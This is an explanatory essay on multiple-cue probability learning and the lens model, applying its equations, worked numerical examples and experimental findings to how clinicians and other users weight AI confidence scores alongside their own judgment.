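# What Multiple-Cue Probability Learning Predicts About How People Weight AI Confidence Scores

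## What a cue-learning experiment is, and how an AI confidence score can be a cue

Multiple-cue probability learning is the experimental study of how people learn, from repeated feedback, how much to trust each of several imperfect indicators of an outcome. Psychologists have worked on it since the 1950s, mostly with artificial materials such as drawn figures, lines and cards. An AI system's confidence score, the number it displays as the chance that its answer is right, is also an imperfect indicator, and its users face a similar learning problem.

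Suppose a doctor is reading an X-ray of a wrist that an AI system has marked "fracture, 80%". The doctor sees a faint line that could be a break or a shadow, considers the swelling and the patient's account of the fall, and decides to treat the wrist as broken. A week later, a second scan shows whether it was. After a hundred such patients, the doctor will have some sense of how informative "80%" is compared with a faint line or a swollen wrist. Cue-learning research bears on how accurate that sense is likely to be.

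### The standard trial

In a laboratory cue-learning experiment, the participant sees some cues, predicts an outcome, and then sees the true outcome. This repeats for between 50 and 400 trials. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, ran a large study with 972 students at Indiana University, who each completed 300 trials at a screen. On every trial, a square or triangle built from vertical or horizontal bars appeared, and the student had three seconds to predict a left or right arrow by typing it. The correct arrow then appeared for two seconds beside the figure and the student's answer. The next figure appeared about a fifth of a second after the screen cleared. Castellan told the students that it was "virtually impossible" to be correct every time, but that how well they did would depend on how much they learned.

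Shape and bar direction are the *cues*, pieces of information that imperfectly indicate an outcome. The arrow is the *criterion*, the outcome the student tries to predict. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, gives the example of college admissions, where the cues might be school grades and test scores, and the criterion might be an applicant's later college average.

A cue's *validity* is the strength of its relation to the criterion, usually given as a correlation. The figure's two features had validities of about .6 and 0 in one of Castellan's two tasks, and about .6 and .4 in the other. If both arrows and both values of a feature are equally common, a validity of .6 means that the right arrow follows one value 80% of the time and the other value 20% of the time. For a validity of .4, the percentages are 70 and 30.

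*Cue utilization* is the correlation between a cue and a person's predictions, just as cue validity is the correlation between the cue and the true outcomes. A student who answers "right" to 70% of the squares and 30% of the triangles has a utilization of .4 for shape. If the validity of shape is .6, this student relies on shape less than its validity warrants.

The arrow that appears after each answer is *outcome feedback*. *Task information* is a direct description of how the cues relate to the criterion. Castellan gave some students the validities every 10 or 20 trials, after explaining that a weight of zero meant a cue was useless and a weight of one meant it would always lead to correct predictions. For the doctor, the second scan is outcome feedback, and a manufacturer's table of how often answers marked 80% were right would be task information.

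Castellan's task was categorical, with two possible cue values and two possible outcomes. Little and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, call tasks with discrete cues "nonmetric" and tasks with continuous cues "metric". In the numerical form of the experiment, participants estimate a quantity. Todd and Hammond showed students cards bearing a circle of varying size, with a chord across it and a pointer on its edge, and the students estimated a number printed on the back (described in Holzworth, 1999, *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*). Other numerical experiments add a test phase. Birnbaum (1976) trained people, with feedback, on separate cues that correlated either .447 or .894 with a number, so that a cue accounted for about a fifth or about four fifths of the number's variation. People then made predictions from single cues and from pairs,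 without feedback to correct them, so their predictions show the weights they had settled on.

The best-known categorical version is the weather prediction task. The participant sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, which makes 14 possible patterns, and predicts rain or sunshine. One card goes with rain 75% of the time and another with sunshine 75% of the time. The other two are weak cues that each go with their outcome 57% of the time. A participant can therefore make the best possible choice and still be told it was wrong. People typically improve from chance to 70–80% correct, according to *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*.

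That overall percentage doesn't show how people use each cue. Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022), in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, gave 22 young adults a 100-trial version with cartoon sea animals instead of cards, in which the strong cues were 80% predictive and the weak ones 60%. Twenty of the 22 beat chance, and those twenty made the better choice on 76% of the trials that had one. They chose correctly 88% of the time when two cues pointed the same way, but only 54% of the time, indistinguishable from guessing, when the two strong cues conflicted and a weak cue should have decided the answer. Most of them seem to have made little use of the weak cues when strong ones were present. A doctor with a good overall record might likewise be ignoring the AI score in the cases where it could break a tie, and the record alone would not show this.

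### Where the method came from

This line of work goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception in Vienna and later at Berkeley. Brunswik held that people never have direct access to what they need to know about and must infer it from cues that are right only some of the time. Most learning experiments of the day always rewarded one response and never the other. Brunswik and Herma (1951) instead used a cue that was right only some of the time. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) describes how 36 people lifted pairs of weights, one in each hand, with the heavier weight on one particular side two thirds of the time. Position was thus a cue to weight with a validity of .33.

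In four of every nine pairs, both weights were heavy or both were light, and Brunswik and Herma asked which side felt heavier on these pairs. People began to feel that the weight was heavier on the side where heavy weights were *rarer*, a contrast illusion that could arise only if they had picked up the pattern. The illusion peaked at the eleventh test trial and then slowly faded, although the pattern continued. Brunswik was unsure whether the decline was typical of probability learning or came from using an illusion to measure it. When asked afterwards which side had been heavier on average, about four fifths of the 22 people questioned chose the wrong side, so they could not correctly report what they had learned.

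Smedslund (1955) ran the first experiments with several cues at once, one with college students and one with children of 13 and 14. The experiment with children was an attempt to turn the procedure into a diagnostic tool for clinical psychology. According to Holzworth's summary, Smedslund concluded that people do learn from multiple uncertain cues, but slowly and inefficiently, and that they differ widely in how fast and how much they learn. Because of these differences, an average learning curve may describe few actual users of AI scores.

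Two research programmes then developed this early work into a field. Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, led one in the United States. Mats Björkman led the other in Sweden, and his student Berndt Brehmer continued it. Hammond and colleagues also devised the lens model equation, which divides a person's accuracy into its sources. By 1999 Holzworth could list 315 publications. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace much of this work to Hammond's conviction that researchers studying judgment have to measure the environment as carefully as the person.

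### A confidence score as a cue

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, put an AI confidence score into the standard trial format. On each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether their judgment was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful cue.

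The criterion in that experiment was whether the AI was right, but the doctor's criterion is whether the wrist is broken. To judge that, the doctor has to combine the score with the AI's answer, because "fracture, 80%" and "no fracture, 80%" have the same score but support opposite conclusions. The doctor's own impression of the image is another cue, which no experimenter controls.

One way to judge such a score is by whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that the stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If 160 of 200 answers marked "80%" are right, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 130 are right, the system is overconfident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models asked to state their own confidence are mostly overconfident.

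A calibrated score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) imagines a Model A that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt. Model B gives 95% to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones, and is right 80% of the time. It is badly calibrated, since answers marked 60% are never right, but a user who has learned what the two scores mean knows exactly which answers to reject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found Model A's problem in practice, on datasets where an AI's confidence was distributed much the same way whether its answers were right or wrong.

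Cue validity, in the laboratory sense, measures this separation. It is a correlation, so it does not change if every score drops by ten points, and a score can have high validity but poor calibration. Poor calibration leads a user to misinterpret the score, but the user can in principle learn from experience to read "95%" as "nearly certain" and "60%" as "wrong". *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a score with no power to separate as "entirely uninformative", and experience cannot help a user get information from a number that never varies.

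A score can pass both tests and still add nothing to what its user already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of an AI that mainly summarizes the X-ray an expert is already looking at. Its information is largely redundant, and improving the AI at reading the same evidence does little for the expert. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) turns the idea into a subtraction:

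added value = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

Here R is the best payoff anyone could achieve from the information in brackets, D is the person's own decisions, and V is the new signal.

The same kind of subtraction shows how far the three forms of worth can diverge. Suppose a doctor sees 200 cases and, working alone, is right on 75% of them, with the same accuracy at every AI confidence score. Some images are sharp and some blurred, and the doctor can see this and knows how the AI performs on each kind. On each case, the doctor adopts whichever answer, their own or the AI's, is more likely to be right. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a common summary in computer science.

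| Score | Calibration error | Validity | Correct decisions without the score | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% (Cacioli's Model A) | 0 points | None: the score never varies | 180 | 180 |
| 95% when right, 60% when wrong (Model B) | 16 points | 1.00 | 160 | 190 |
| 90% on 100 sharp images, 60% on 100 blurred ones, both calibrated | 0 points | .35 | 165 | 165 |
| 80% on 100 images, 70% on 100 others, both calibrated, for a reason the doctor cannot see | 0 points | .12 | 150 | 155 |

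The worst-calibrated score, in the last row, helps the doctor most, bringing five more correct decisions. The score that follows image sharpness has about three times its validity but adds nothing, because the doctor can already see the blur and knows to distrust the AI on blurry images. A doctor who learned only that highly scored answers tend to be right would put more weight on the sharpness score, and might count the blur twice, once by eye and once through the score.

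### What the comparison assumes

Treating the doctor as a participant in a cue-learning experiment assumes that the doctor sees repeated cases. Castellan's students saw 300 figures of the same type in one sitting. A doctor might need months to see 300 wrists, with knees and shoulders in between, and the score may not be equally informative for each joint.

It also assumes that the doctor sees the outcomes. Li and Steyvers gave feedback immediately after every judgment, and they expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or never comes, as often happens at work.

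The score also has to keep the same meaning while the doctor is learning to use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that further training on human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, and that a confidence figure written in a model's answer measures something different from one computed from its internal probabilities. An update could therefore change what "80%" means without changing the display. People can adjust to such a change, but with a delay. In a 1965 study that Holzworth summarizes, Peterson, Hammond and Summers had 29 nurses learn three cues with weights of two thirds, one third and zero, then reversed the order of the weights after 100 trials and changed nothing else. The nurses had ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials, but after the reversal they did not get the new ranking right until the third block of 20 (trials 41 to 60).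 A doctor who learns the true outcome of three cases a week would take between three and five months to see that many.

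## The lens model: how accuracy divides into knowledge, consistency and predictability

Brunswik's lens model, and the equation that later researchers built on it, can be used to distinguish three reasons why a doctor might keep misjudging wrist images with an AI's help. The doctor may have the wrong idea of how much the AI's score is worth. Or the doctor may have the right idea but apply it inconsistently, relying on the score for one patient and overlooking it for the next. Or the score and the image together may not contain enough information for anyone to do better. All three can produce the same number of wrong answers, so counting errors isn't enough to tell them apart.

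### Two models of the same cases

Brunswik compared cues to a lens. Something hidden, such as a fracture, affects many things that a doctor can see, and the doctor combines these into one judgment, somewhat as a lens gathers light. In *Cognitive Engineering* (2006), Kirlik describes the lens model as two joined models, one of the environment and one of the person. Both have the same form, so a researcher can compare them term by term.

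To apply this to the doctor, a researcher needs four numbers for each patient. X1 is the AI score, merged with the AI's answer so that "fracture, 80%" counts as an 80% chance of a fracture and "no fracture, 80%" as a 20% chance. X2 is the doctor's own impression of the image, which the researcher can get by asking for a percentage before the score appears. Ys is the doctor's final judgment, also a percentage. Ye is the truth from the second scan, 1 for a fracture and 0 for none. With two cues, the models that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out are:

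Ye = βe1·X1 + βe2·X2 + εe

Ys = βs1·X1 + βs2·X2 + εs

Linear regression finds the weights (the βs) in both equations. In the first, they are the weights that best predict the truth, and εe is the part of the truth they don't predict. In the second, they are the weights that best predict the doctor's judgments, and εs is the part of those judgments they don't predict. The doctor doesn't need to know these weights or do any arithmetic, because the weights only describe how the final judgments vary with the cues.

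### Deriving the equation

*Achievement*, written ra, is the correlation between the person's judgments and the criterion. The lens model equation divides it into components and can be derived in a few steps.

Put both Ye and Ys on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the correlation between them is simply the average of their product. Each is the sum of a predicted part, written Ŷ, and a leftover part, ε. Multiplying (Ŷe + εe) by (Ŷs + εs) gives four products, and ra is the sum of their averages:

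ra = avg(Ŷe·Ŷs) + avg(Ŷe·εs) + avg(εe·Ŷs) + avg(εe·εs)

The two middle terms are zero because both predictions are weighted sums of the same cues, and the leftovers from a regression are uncorrelated with its cues and therefore with any weighted sum of them.

Two terms remain. The average product of two variables with means of 0 is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of the predicted truth is Re, the correlation between the truth and its best linear prediction, and that of the leftover is √(1−Re²). The same holds on the person's side with Rs. Let G be the correlation between the two predictions and C the correlation between the two leftovers. Then:

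ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Tucker published this form in 1964. Re is *predictability*, or how well the best linear rule could do with these cues. It is a property of the task, so training the doctor won't change it. G is *matching*, which psychologists often call knowledge. It measures how closely predictions from the person's weights match those from the best weights. Rs is *consistency*, or how regularly the person applies the same weights from case to case.

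If C is zero, achievement is the product of the other three terms, so it cannot exceed Re, however knowledgeable or consistent the person is. Kirlik concludes that some error is bound to occur wherever the environment is uncertain, and that one should ask how well a person's judgments fit the environment on average. One missed fracture is therefore little evidence that a doctor weights the score wrongly.

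*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* found that nurses judged patients' risk less accurately when they faced physical simulations of patients than when they read the same kind of case on paper. Decomposing their judgments with the lens model equation showed that they used the vital signs just as consistently in the simulations, but with lower matching, meaning that the way they used those signs fitted the outcomes less well. A checklist meant to make the nurses more consistent would therefore not have addressed the cause of their lower accuracy.

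C is harder to interpret. Karelaia and Hogarth note that it can differ from zero when the analyst has left out a cue or when people use cues in a nonlinear way. Suppose the doctor also considers how the patient fell, which the researcher did not record. If this information helps to predict a fracture, the doctor's leftover and the truth's leftover will rise and fall together, and C will be positive. Rs will also be below 1, because the two recorded cues don't fully explain the doctor's judgments. So a low Rs may mean that the doctor is careless or that the doctor knows something the researcher doesn't. The only ways to tell which are to check whether C is positive or to ask the doctor to judge the same cases twice.

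### The best weights for two correlated cues

The AI and the doctor look at the same X-ray, so their opinions will usually correlate. This correlation between cues, called *redundancy*, changes how much weight each cue should get.

Let r1 and r2 be the validities of the two cues and r12 the correlation between them, with everything still on the standard scale. The first cue's validity has two sources. One is its own weight, β1. The other is what it picks up through its overlap with the second cue, β2·r12. The second cue works the same way, which gives two equations:

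r1 = β1 + β2·r12

r2 = β2 + β1·r12

Solving them gives the best weights, and from these the predictability of the task:

β1 = (r1 − r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

β2 = (r2 − r1·r12) / (1 − r12²)

Re² = β1·r1 + β2·r2

If the cues are uncorrelated, each one's best weight is its validity. As the correlation grows, the weaker cue loses weight faster than the stronger one, because more of its information is already in the stronger one. When r12 reaches r2/r1, the weaker cue's best weight is zero. For example, if a doctor's impression has a validity of .5 and the score has a validity of .7, the doctor should ignore the impression when the two correlate at about .71, even though the impression alone is a decent guide to the truth.

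### A score somewhat better than its user

Take those same validities, .7 for the AI score and .5 for the doctor's impression, but a more modest correlation of .4 between them. The best weights are:

β1 = (.7 − .5 × .4) / (1 − .16) = .50 / .84 ≈ .60

β2 = (.5 − .7 × .4) / (1 − .16) = .22 / .84 ≈ .26

The score should get somewhat more than twice the weight of the impression. Re² is .60 × .7 + .26 × .5, or about .55, so Re is about .74. That is the most a linear rule can achieve here, only slightly better than the .70 the score achieves alone.

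Now suppose the doctor gives the two cues equal weight. These are *flattened weights*, meaning that they differ less from one another than the true validities do. For any pair of weights w1 and w2, the correlation between the weighted sum and the truth is:

(w1·r1 + w2·r2) / √(w1² + w2² + 2·w1·w2·r12)

With equal weights this is 1.2/√2.8, or about .72. Dividing by Re gives a G of about .97. The doctor has the weights wrong by a factor of more than two but has lost about 3% of the possible achievement. The loss is small because two positively correlated cues tend to point the same way, and when they do, it hardly matters which one gets more weight.

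Inconsistency lowers achievement much more than the equal weights do. If Rs is .8, about the average that Karelaia and Hogarth found across 259 task environments, and C is zero, achievement is .97 × .74 × .8, or about .57. Using the best weights with the same consistency would raise it only to .59, while applying the equal weights with perfect consistency would raise it to .72. Helping this doctor use the score more consistently would therefore do far more good than explaining exactly how much weight it deserves.

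By the same numbers, the doctor with the AI does worse (.57) than the AI score alone (.70). Better weights alone would not close this gap. Even with the best weights, the doctor would need an Rs of about .95 to match someone who simply copied the score, and with equal weights about .98. The doctor could also catch up through C, by knowing something useful that neither recorded cue contains. With equal weights and an Rs of .8, a C of about .31 would be enough. Whether a real doctor has that much extra knowledge is an empirical question, and the accuracy case for keeping a person in the decision depends heavily on the answer.

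Karelaia and Hogarth use the product G·Re to measure the achievement one would get by replacing the judge with a regression model of the judge, a procedure called bootstrapping. The model keeps the judge's imperfect weights but applies them consistently. For this doctor, the model's achievement would be .72, compared with the doctor's own .57.

One mistake barely shows up in the correlation measure. Suppose the doctor has learned both validities perfectly and uses them as weights, .7 and .5, ignoring the overlap between the cues. G is still about .99. But the weighted sum varies about 36% more than the best predictions do, because the doctor has counted the shared evidence twice. The doctor's percentages will be too close to 0 and 100. Achievement is a correlation, so it doesn't change when all judgments become more extreme by the same factor, and the equation shows almost none of the error.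 If the doctor has to choose a treatment at a fixed level of risk, the extra certainty can do real harm, and researchers have found radiologists making this kind of error with AI.

### A score much better than its user

Equal weights sometimes lose more accuracy than this. Suppose the score has a validity of .8, the doctor's impression has a validity of .2, and the two correlate at .1, as might happen with a strong system and a doctor working outside their speciality. The best weights are now about .79 and .12, a ratio of six and a half to one, and Re is about .81.

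With equal weights, the doctor's combined judgment correlates 1.0/√2.2, or about .67, with the truth, and G falls to about .83. Equal weighting now lowers the highest possible achievement by 17%, nearly as much as the 20% reduction from an Rs of .8. Because G and Rs multiply, the two together leave achievement at .54. The table shows both cases with several ways of weighting the cues, all with C assumed to be zero.

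| How the doctor weights the cues | Validities .7 and .5: G | Achievement if Rs = 1 | Achievement if Rs = .8 | Validities .8 and .2: G | Achievement if Rs = 1 | Achievement if Rs = .8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 1.00 | .74 | .59 | 1.00 | .81 | .65 |
| Twice as much on the score | 1.00 | .74 | .59 | .96 | .77 | .62 |
| Equal weights | .97 | .72 | .57 | .83 | .67 | .54 |
| Score only | .95 | .70 | .56 | .99 | .80 | .64 |
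| Own impression only | .68 | .50 | .40 | .25 | .20 | .16 |

In the second row, too, G changes little across a wide range of weights. A doctor who gives the score twice the weight of the impression, when it deserves six and a half times, still has a G of .96. Most of the loss in G occurs between that weighting and equal weights. But combining the cues adds almost nothing here, since the score alone has a G of .99. A doctor who weights the two equally, which may seem modest and fair, has a much lower G than one who relies only on the score.

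How much accuracy flattening loses depends on the gap in accuracy between the AI and its user. When the two are roughly comparable, a researcher might find strongly flattened weights and almost no loss of accuracy. If the AI then improves and the doctor keeps weighting the cues the same way, the same flattened weights cause a larger loss. The doctor would have no obvious way to notice, because their own achievement would barely change. In these examples it would fall from .57 to .54, while the best achievable rose from .74 to .81.

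### Lens-model studies of automated aids

The judge in the equation can be an automated aid, since an aid also turns cues into judgments. Researchers can therefore model the aid in the same way as a person and compare its judgments with both the person's and the truth. *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (2003) applies a version of the model with several judges to collision detection, measuring how similar human judgments are to those of candidate alerting algorithms. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model to compare organizations with language models, checking whether they weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree.

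*Human-Automated Judge Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2008) presents the most developed method for studying a person and an aid together. The task was a simplified form of air traffic control. The participant's own aircraft sat at the centre of a cockpit display, and a second aircraft approached. After watching it for 15 to 30 seconds, the participant judged the probability that it would come within five nautical miles. Sixteen people took part in three phases of up to 180 trials each. They judged alone in the first phase, worked with an automated judge in the second, and tried to predict the automated judge's answers in the third.

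Each phase provides a measure that the others can't. The first measures the person's own achievement, unaffected by the aid. Bass and Pritchett used the second to measure *conflict* (the disagreement between the person and the aid), *compromise* (the person's movement toward the automated judgment) and *adaptation* (the change in the person's own way of judging). The third measures whether the person understands the aid, which is different from relying on it, because a person can follow a system faithfully without knowing when it will output 80% and when 40%.

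They also varied, between participants, whether the sensor data were noisy during training and whether the display showed how the automated judge reached its judgments. The display affected both conflict and compromise. Participants learned from the automated judge over time, and those who judged better on their own were also better at predicting it. Bass and Pritchett (2002), in *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, had earlier reported that the better judges also tended to overestimate how close their judgments were to the automated judge's.

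Bass and Pritchett's later book chapter describes this as a distinction between actual and assumed similarity. It suggests one way that good judges in particular might go wrong when using AI scores. Someone who believes that the system judges cases much as they do won't be surprised when it agrees with them, and may not look for the cases where it is more accurate. But this was only a trend, and the study had sixteen people across four conditions, or about four in each. It is better evidence that researchers can measure these things than of how large they are.

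In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), Seong and Bisantz examined whether people can use an aid properly once they know how good it is. Participants identified aircraft with the help of aids of varying quality. Like a confidence score, each aid condensed several measurements into one simple estimate. Only some participants also received information about the aid, based on the lens model.

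Both performance and trust depended on the aid's quality. Participants given the information performed significantly better than those without it, and their trust matched the aid's quality more closely. They could also compensate for a poor aid, which is consistent with the equation. A person who knows how an aid's estimates relate to the truth can discount or correct them, while a person who knows only that the aid is sometimes wrong can do little except trust all its estimates somewhat less.

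The information worked like the task information in a cue-learning experiment, except that it described one cue, the aid, in detail. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a chapter on the same line of research, recommends giving such information in advance, as "feedforward". A hospital could tell its doctors how reliable an AI score is before the first patient arrives, instead of waiting for them to learn this from a hundred follow-up scans.

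*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, applies the lens model to people's judgments of the AI system itself. In its Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the criterion is the system's actual trustworthiness, and the person's judgment is its perceived trustworthiness. Users can't observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as reported accuracy, a company's logo, an explanation, or the confidence levels that the system attaches to its answers. For the doctor, a confidence score is therefore a cue both to whether this wrist is broken and to whether the system is good.

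According to the model, an accurate assessment requires the system to provide relevant, available cues and the user to detect them and use them appropriately. The usual lens model combines detection and use into one number. If a regression gives the AI score a weight of zero, the doctor may have considered the score and rejected it, or may never have noticed it in the corner of the screen. The display's designer would need to respond quite differently in each case.

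Schlicker and colleagues also make the criterion depend on the user. A novice who wants a system that beats their own performance might be satisfied with 85% accuracy, while an expert would require 95%. Two doctors could then disagree about whether the same system deserves trust, and both be right. This is reasonable as an account of trust, but it makes matching harder to measure because no single set of weights is best for everybody. The paper is conceptual and does not test its four-part account. It draws support from earlier experiments, including some in which lay people gave more weight to a small sample of their own experience with a system than to large-scale tests of it.

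### What a linear description leaves out

Regression weights describe how judgments vary with cues over a whole set of cases. They can be badly wrong as a description of what the doctor was thinking.

In the first worked case, the two cues have validities of .7 and .5 and a correlation of .4. Suppose a doctor never combines them, but copies the AI score for a random half of the patients and follows their own impression for the other half. A regression over all the patients will give the two cues equal weights and an Rs of about .84. Achievement will be .60, halfway between the two validities. A second doctor who averages the two cues for every patient, with some random slips, could also have an Rs of .84, and the equation would give identical values for both doctors. Telling the second doctor to be more careful might help, but the first has no slips to correct and would need to learn to combine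 the two opinions.

Karelaia and Hogarth concede the general point. The method estimates one set of weights per person, so it assumes that the person applies the same weights on every trial, although people may well rely on different cues at different times. It also doesn't show the order in which someone looks at the cues or when they stop looking. Gigerenzer and Kurz, two psychologists who study simple decision rules, objected on these grounds that a good statistical fit doesn't show that anyone weighs and adds cues. A person might instead use a rule called take-the-best, looking at the most valid cue first and deciding on that alone if it favours one option. Later experiments by Bröder limit this objection. Take-the-best users were a majority only when looking up cues had a cost, cues appeared one after another and participants received feedback. In other settings, most participants did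 seem to weigh and add.

Yoon, He and Bolton's *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis* (2016) reanalysed 45 trials from each of six participants in the air traffic study, all from the first phase, before the automated judge appeared. The task was close to linear, and Re and G were both higher than is usual in lens-model research, but achievement and Rs were low. On the standard reading, the participants knew roughly what to do but did it inconsistently. Yoon and colleagues then fitted a type of neural network that can capture nonlinear patterns to the same judgments, and it predicted them significantly better than regression did. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore have been a regular strategy that a linear model could not describe.

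The comparison has weaknesses. The network worked from nine measurements on the display and the regression from two derived quantities, so the gain could come from the inputs rather than the shape. Yoon and colleagues also tested the network on the same trials they used to fit it, which favours a flexible method. But the network predicted the true probabilities *worse* than regression did, so it was not better at fitting everything. The linear weights also revealed that two of the six participants treated a larger expected miss distance as a sign of greater danger, which is backwards, and these two had the lowest achievement. The network's weights had no clear relation to achievement.

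Another remedy is to model the decision as it unfolds. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) combines the lens model with a diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options. In this model, evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person then gives the corresponding answer. Strong evidence reaches a threshold sooner and is more likely to reach the correct one, so the model predicts response times as well as choices.

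In this version of the model, the speed at which evidence builds up on a trial depends on how informative the visible cues are, multiplied by the person's *sensitivity* to that information. Someone with zero sensitivity is therefore guessing, even when the cues are good. Sensitivity may drift from trial to trial, as may the distance between the thresholds, which represents caution. The model also allows a fixed amount of extra time for taking in each additional cue.

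Scholten and colleagues fitted this to data from two earlier experiments with 98 and 160 participants, who each completed 246 trials of a task much like the weather prediction task. Four faces replaced the cards, and participants predicted whether a witness was telling the truth or, in some conditions, whether a gamble would win. Each face went with the positive outcome 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. For some participants the more trustworthy-looking faces indicated the positive outcome, and for others the less trustworthy-looking faces did.

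Estimated sensitivity rose with practice in every condition. The model allowed it to rise or fall, so the increase came from the data. Sensitivity was generally higher when the faces' looks agreed with what they predicted, though in the gambling task the people with misleading faces had caught up by the end. Participants also became less cautious with practice, and each extra face added about 150 milliseconds. An ordinary lens-model analysis of choices could have shown people becoming more accurate, but not whether they were learning what the cues meant or settling for less evidence before answering. A doctor who gets quicker with an AI score over several months might be doing either.

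This model also has an important limitation for AI scores. Its input is the combined informativeness of all the cues on the screen, calculated from the true probabilities. Its sensitivity term measures how closely a person's choices follow that total, but the model does not assign a separate weight to each face or include a rule for how people learn from an outcome. To find out whether someone gives a strong cue too little weight and a weak one too much, a researcher still has to vary the cues separately and see how far the judgments move.

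## Experiments on how people weight cues of unequal validity

In a 1965 experiment, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people three cues of unequal value over 200 trials and compared the weights people used with the best ones. According to Holzworth, the best weights were .50, .33 and .17, and people's weights were about .41, .33 and .21. People ranked the cues correctly, and their average weights for the three cues stayed clearly different after the first 40 trials. But they gave the strongest cue only about twice the weight of the weakest, when it should have had about three times the weight.

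### The right order, but too little difference

Flattened weights are easy to confuse with inconsistency, because both can lower the weight of the best cue. But random slips, such as misreading a cue or pressing the wrong key, weaken the relation between a person's answers and every cue by the same factor, so the ratios between the weights don't change. People's consistency (Rs) in this experiment was about .90, and slips of that size would reduce the best weights to .45, .30 and .15. Slips could not raise the weakest cue's weight above its best value of .17, but people gave it .21.

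| | Strongest cue | Middle cue | Weakest cue | Strongest divided by weakest | Matching (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | .50 | .33 | .17 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Best weights with random slips | .45 | .30 | .15 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Average weights people used | .41 | .33 | .21 | 2.0 | .99 |
| Equal weights | .33 | .33 | .33 | 1.0 | .93 |

The values of G in the table assume that the cues were uncorrelated and varied equally. To tell whether the doctor undervalues the AI score, a researcher also needs to compare the score's weight with the weights of the other cues. A weak correlation between the score and the doctor's judgments isn't enough, because a doctor who applied perfect weights inconsistently would produce one too.

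People's achievement was about .73, when .83 was possible. The average weights give a G of .99, which with an Rs of .90 would put achievement at .74, so on these figures inconsistency accounts for nearly all of the loss. But a G of .99 slightly overstates how well individuals weighted the cues. The correlation between people's answers and the best answers was about .85, and dividing this by .90 gives a typical G of about .94. The average weights were closer to the best ones than most individuals' own weights were because people erred in different directions and their errors partly cancelled.

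Average weights can even be flat when no individual's weights are. If five people in six use the best weights and the sixth swaps the weights of the strongest and weakest cues, the average weights are .44, .33 and .22, a ratio of 2 to 1 between strongest and weakest, and the average G is .95. Both figures are close to what Peterson, Hammond and Summers found. So their result could mean that most people flatten their weights somewhat, or that most people are right and a few are badly wrong. The difference would matter to a hospital, because a few doctors who have misunderstood the AI score need different help from a whole department that slightly undervalues it.

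Two experiments by Uhl, also in Holzworth's bibliography, show when unequal weights are hardest to learn. In the first (1963), 80 students learned tasks in which the weights ranged from equal to completely one-sided. They did worst when the weights differed slightly, a little better when the weights were equal, and much better when the differences were large. In the second (1966), Uhl kept the relative validities of three cues fixed and varied the noise, so that the cues together explained all, two thirds, one third or none of the variation in the criterion. Performance over 360 trials was steadily worse at higher noise levels. Some of that decline was unavoidable, but people added to it by relying less on the cues and spreading their answers too widely. The best strategy in a noisy task is still to apply the right weights every time, but to keep answers closer to the average.

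### Cues of equal validity that people use unequally

How people weight cues also depends on what the cues look like. Edgell, Neace and colleagues, in *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, had 118 students diagnose imaginary patients with disease X or disease O. Each patient's test results appeared as a circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small. For each student, two of the three features were informative. One value of an informative feature went with disease X 70% of the time, and the other value 30%. When both informative features favoured the same disease, that disease was correct 90% of the time. When they disagreed, the two diseases were equally likely.

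Edgell and colleagues measure validity as the distance from 50%, so a 70/30 cue has a validity of .2 (half the correlation used elsewhere, .4). They measure utilization the same way. A student who always made the best choice, and guessed when the features disagreed, would have a utilization of .25 for each informative feature. After 400 trials, average utilization ranged from .06 for size to .16 for colour, meaning that students followed the figure's size on about 56% of trials and its colour on about 66%. An earlier experiment had found the three features equally easy to use when only one was informative, so their *salience*, the degree to which appearance alone affects a cue's use, was not a fixed property of each feature.

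A second experiment with 121 students reversed what each feature meant, so a circle, which had usually indicated disease O, now usually indicated disease X. The utilization of shape dropped from .13–.15 to .03–.04, while that of colour and size changed little. The circle's resemblance to the letter O had apparently helped students in the first experiment, even though the circle was coloured and several centimetres wide and the O was an ordinary letter on the screen. Hundreds of trials of feedback did not remove the effect.

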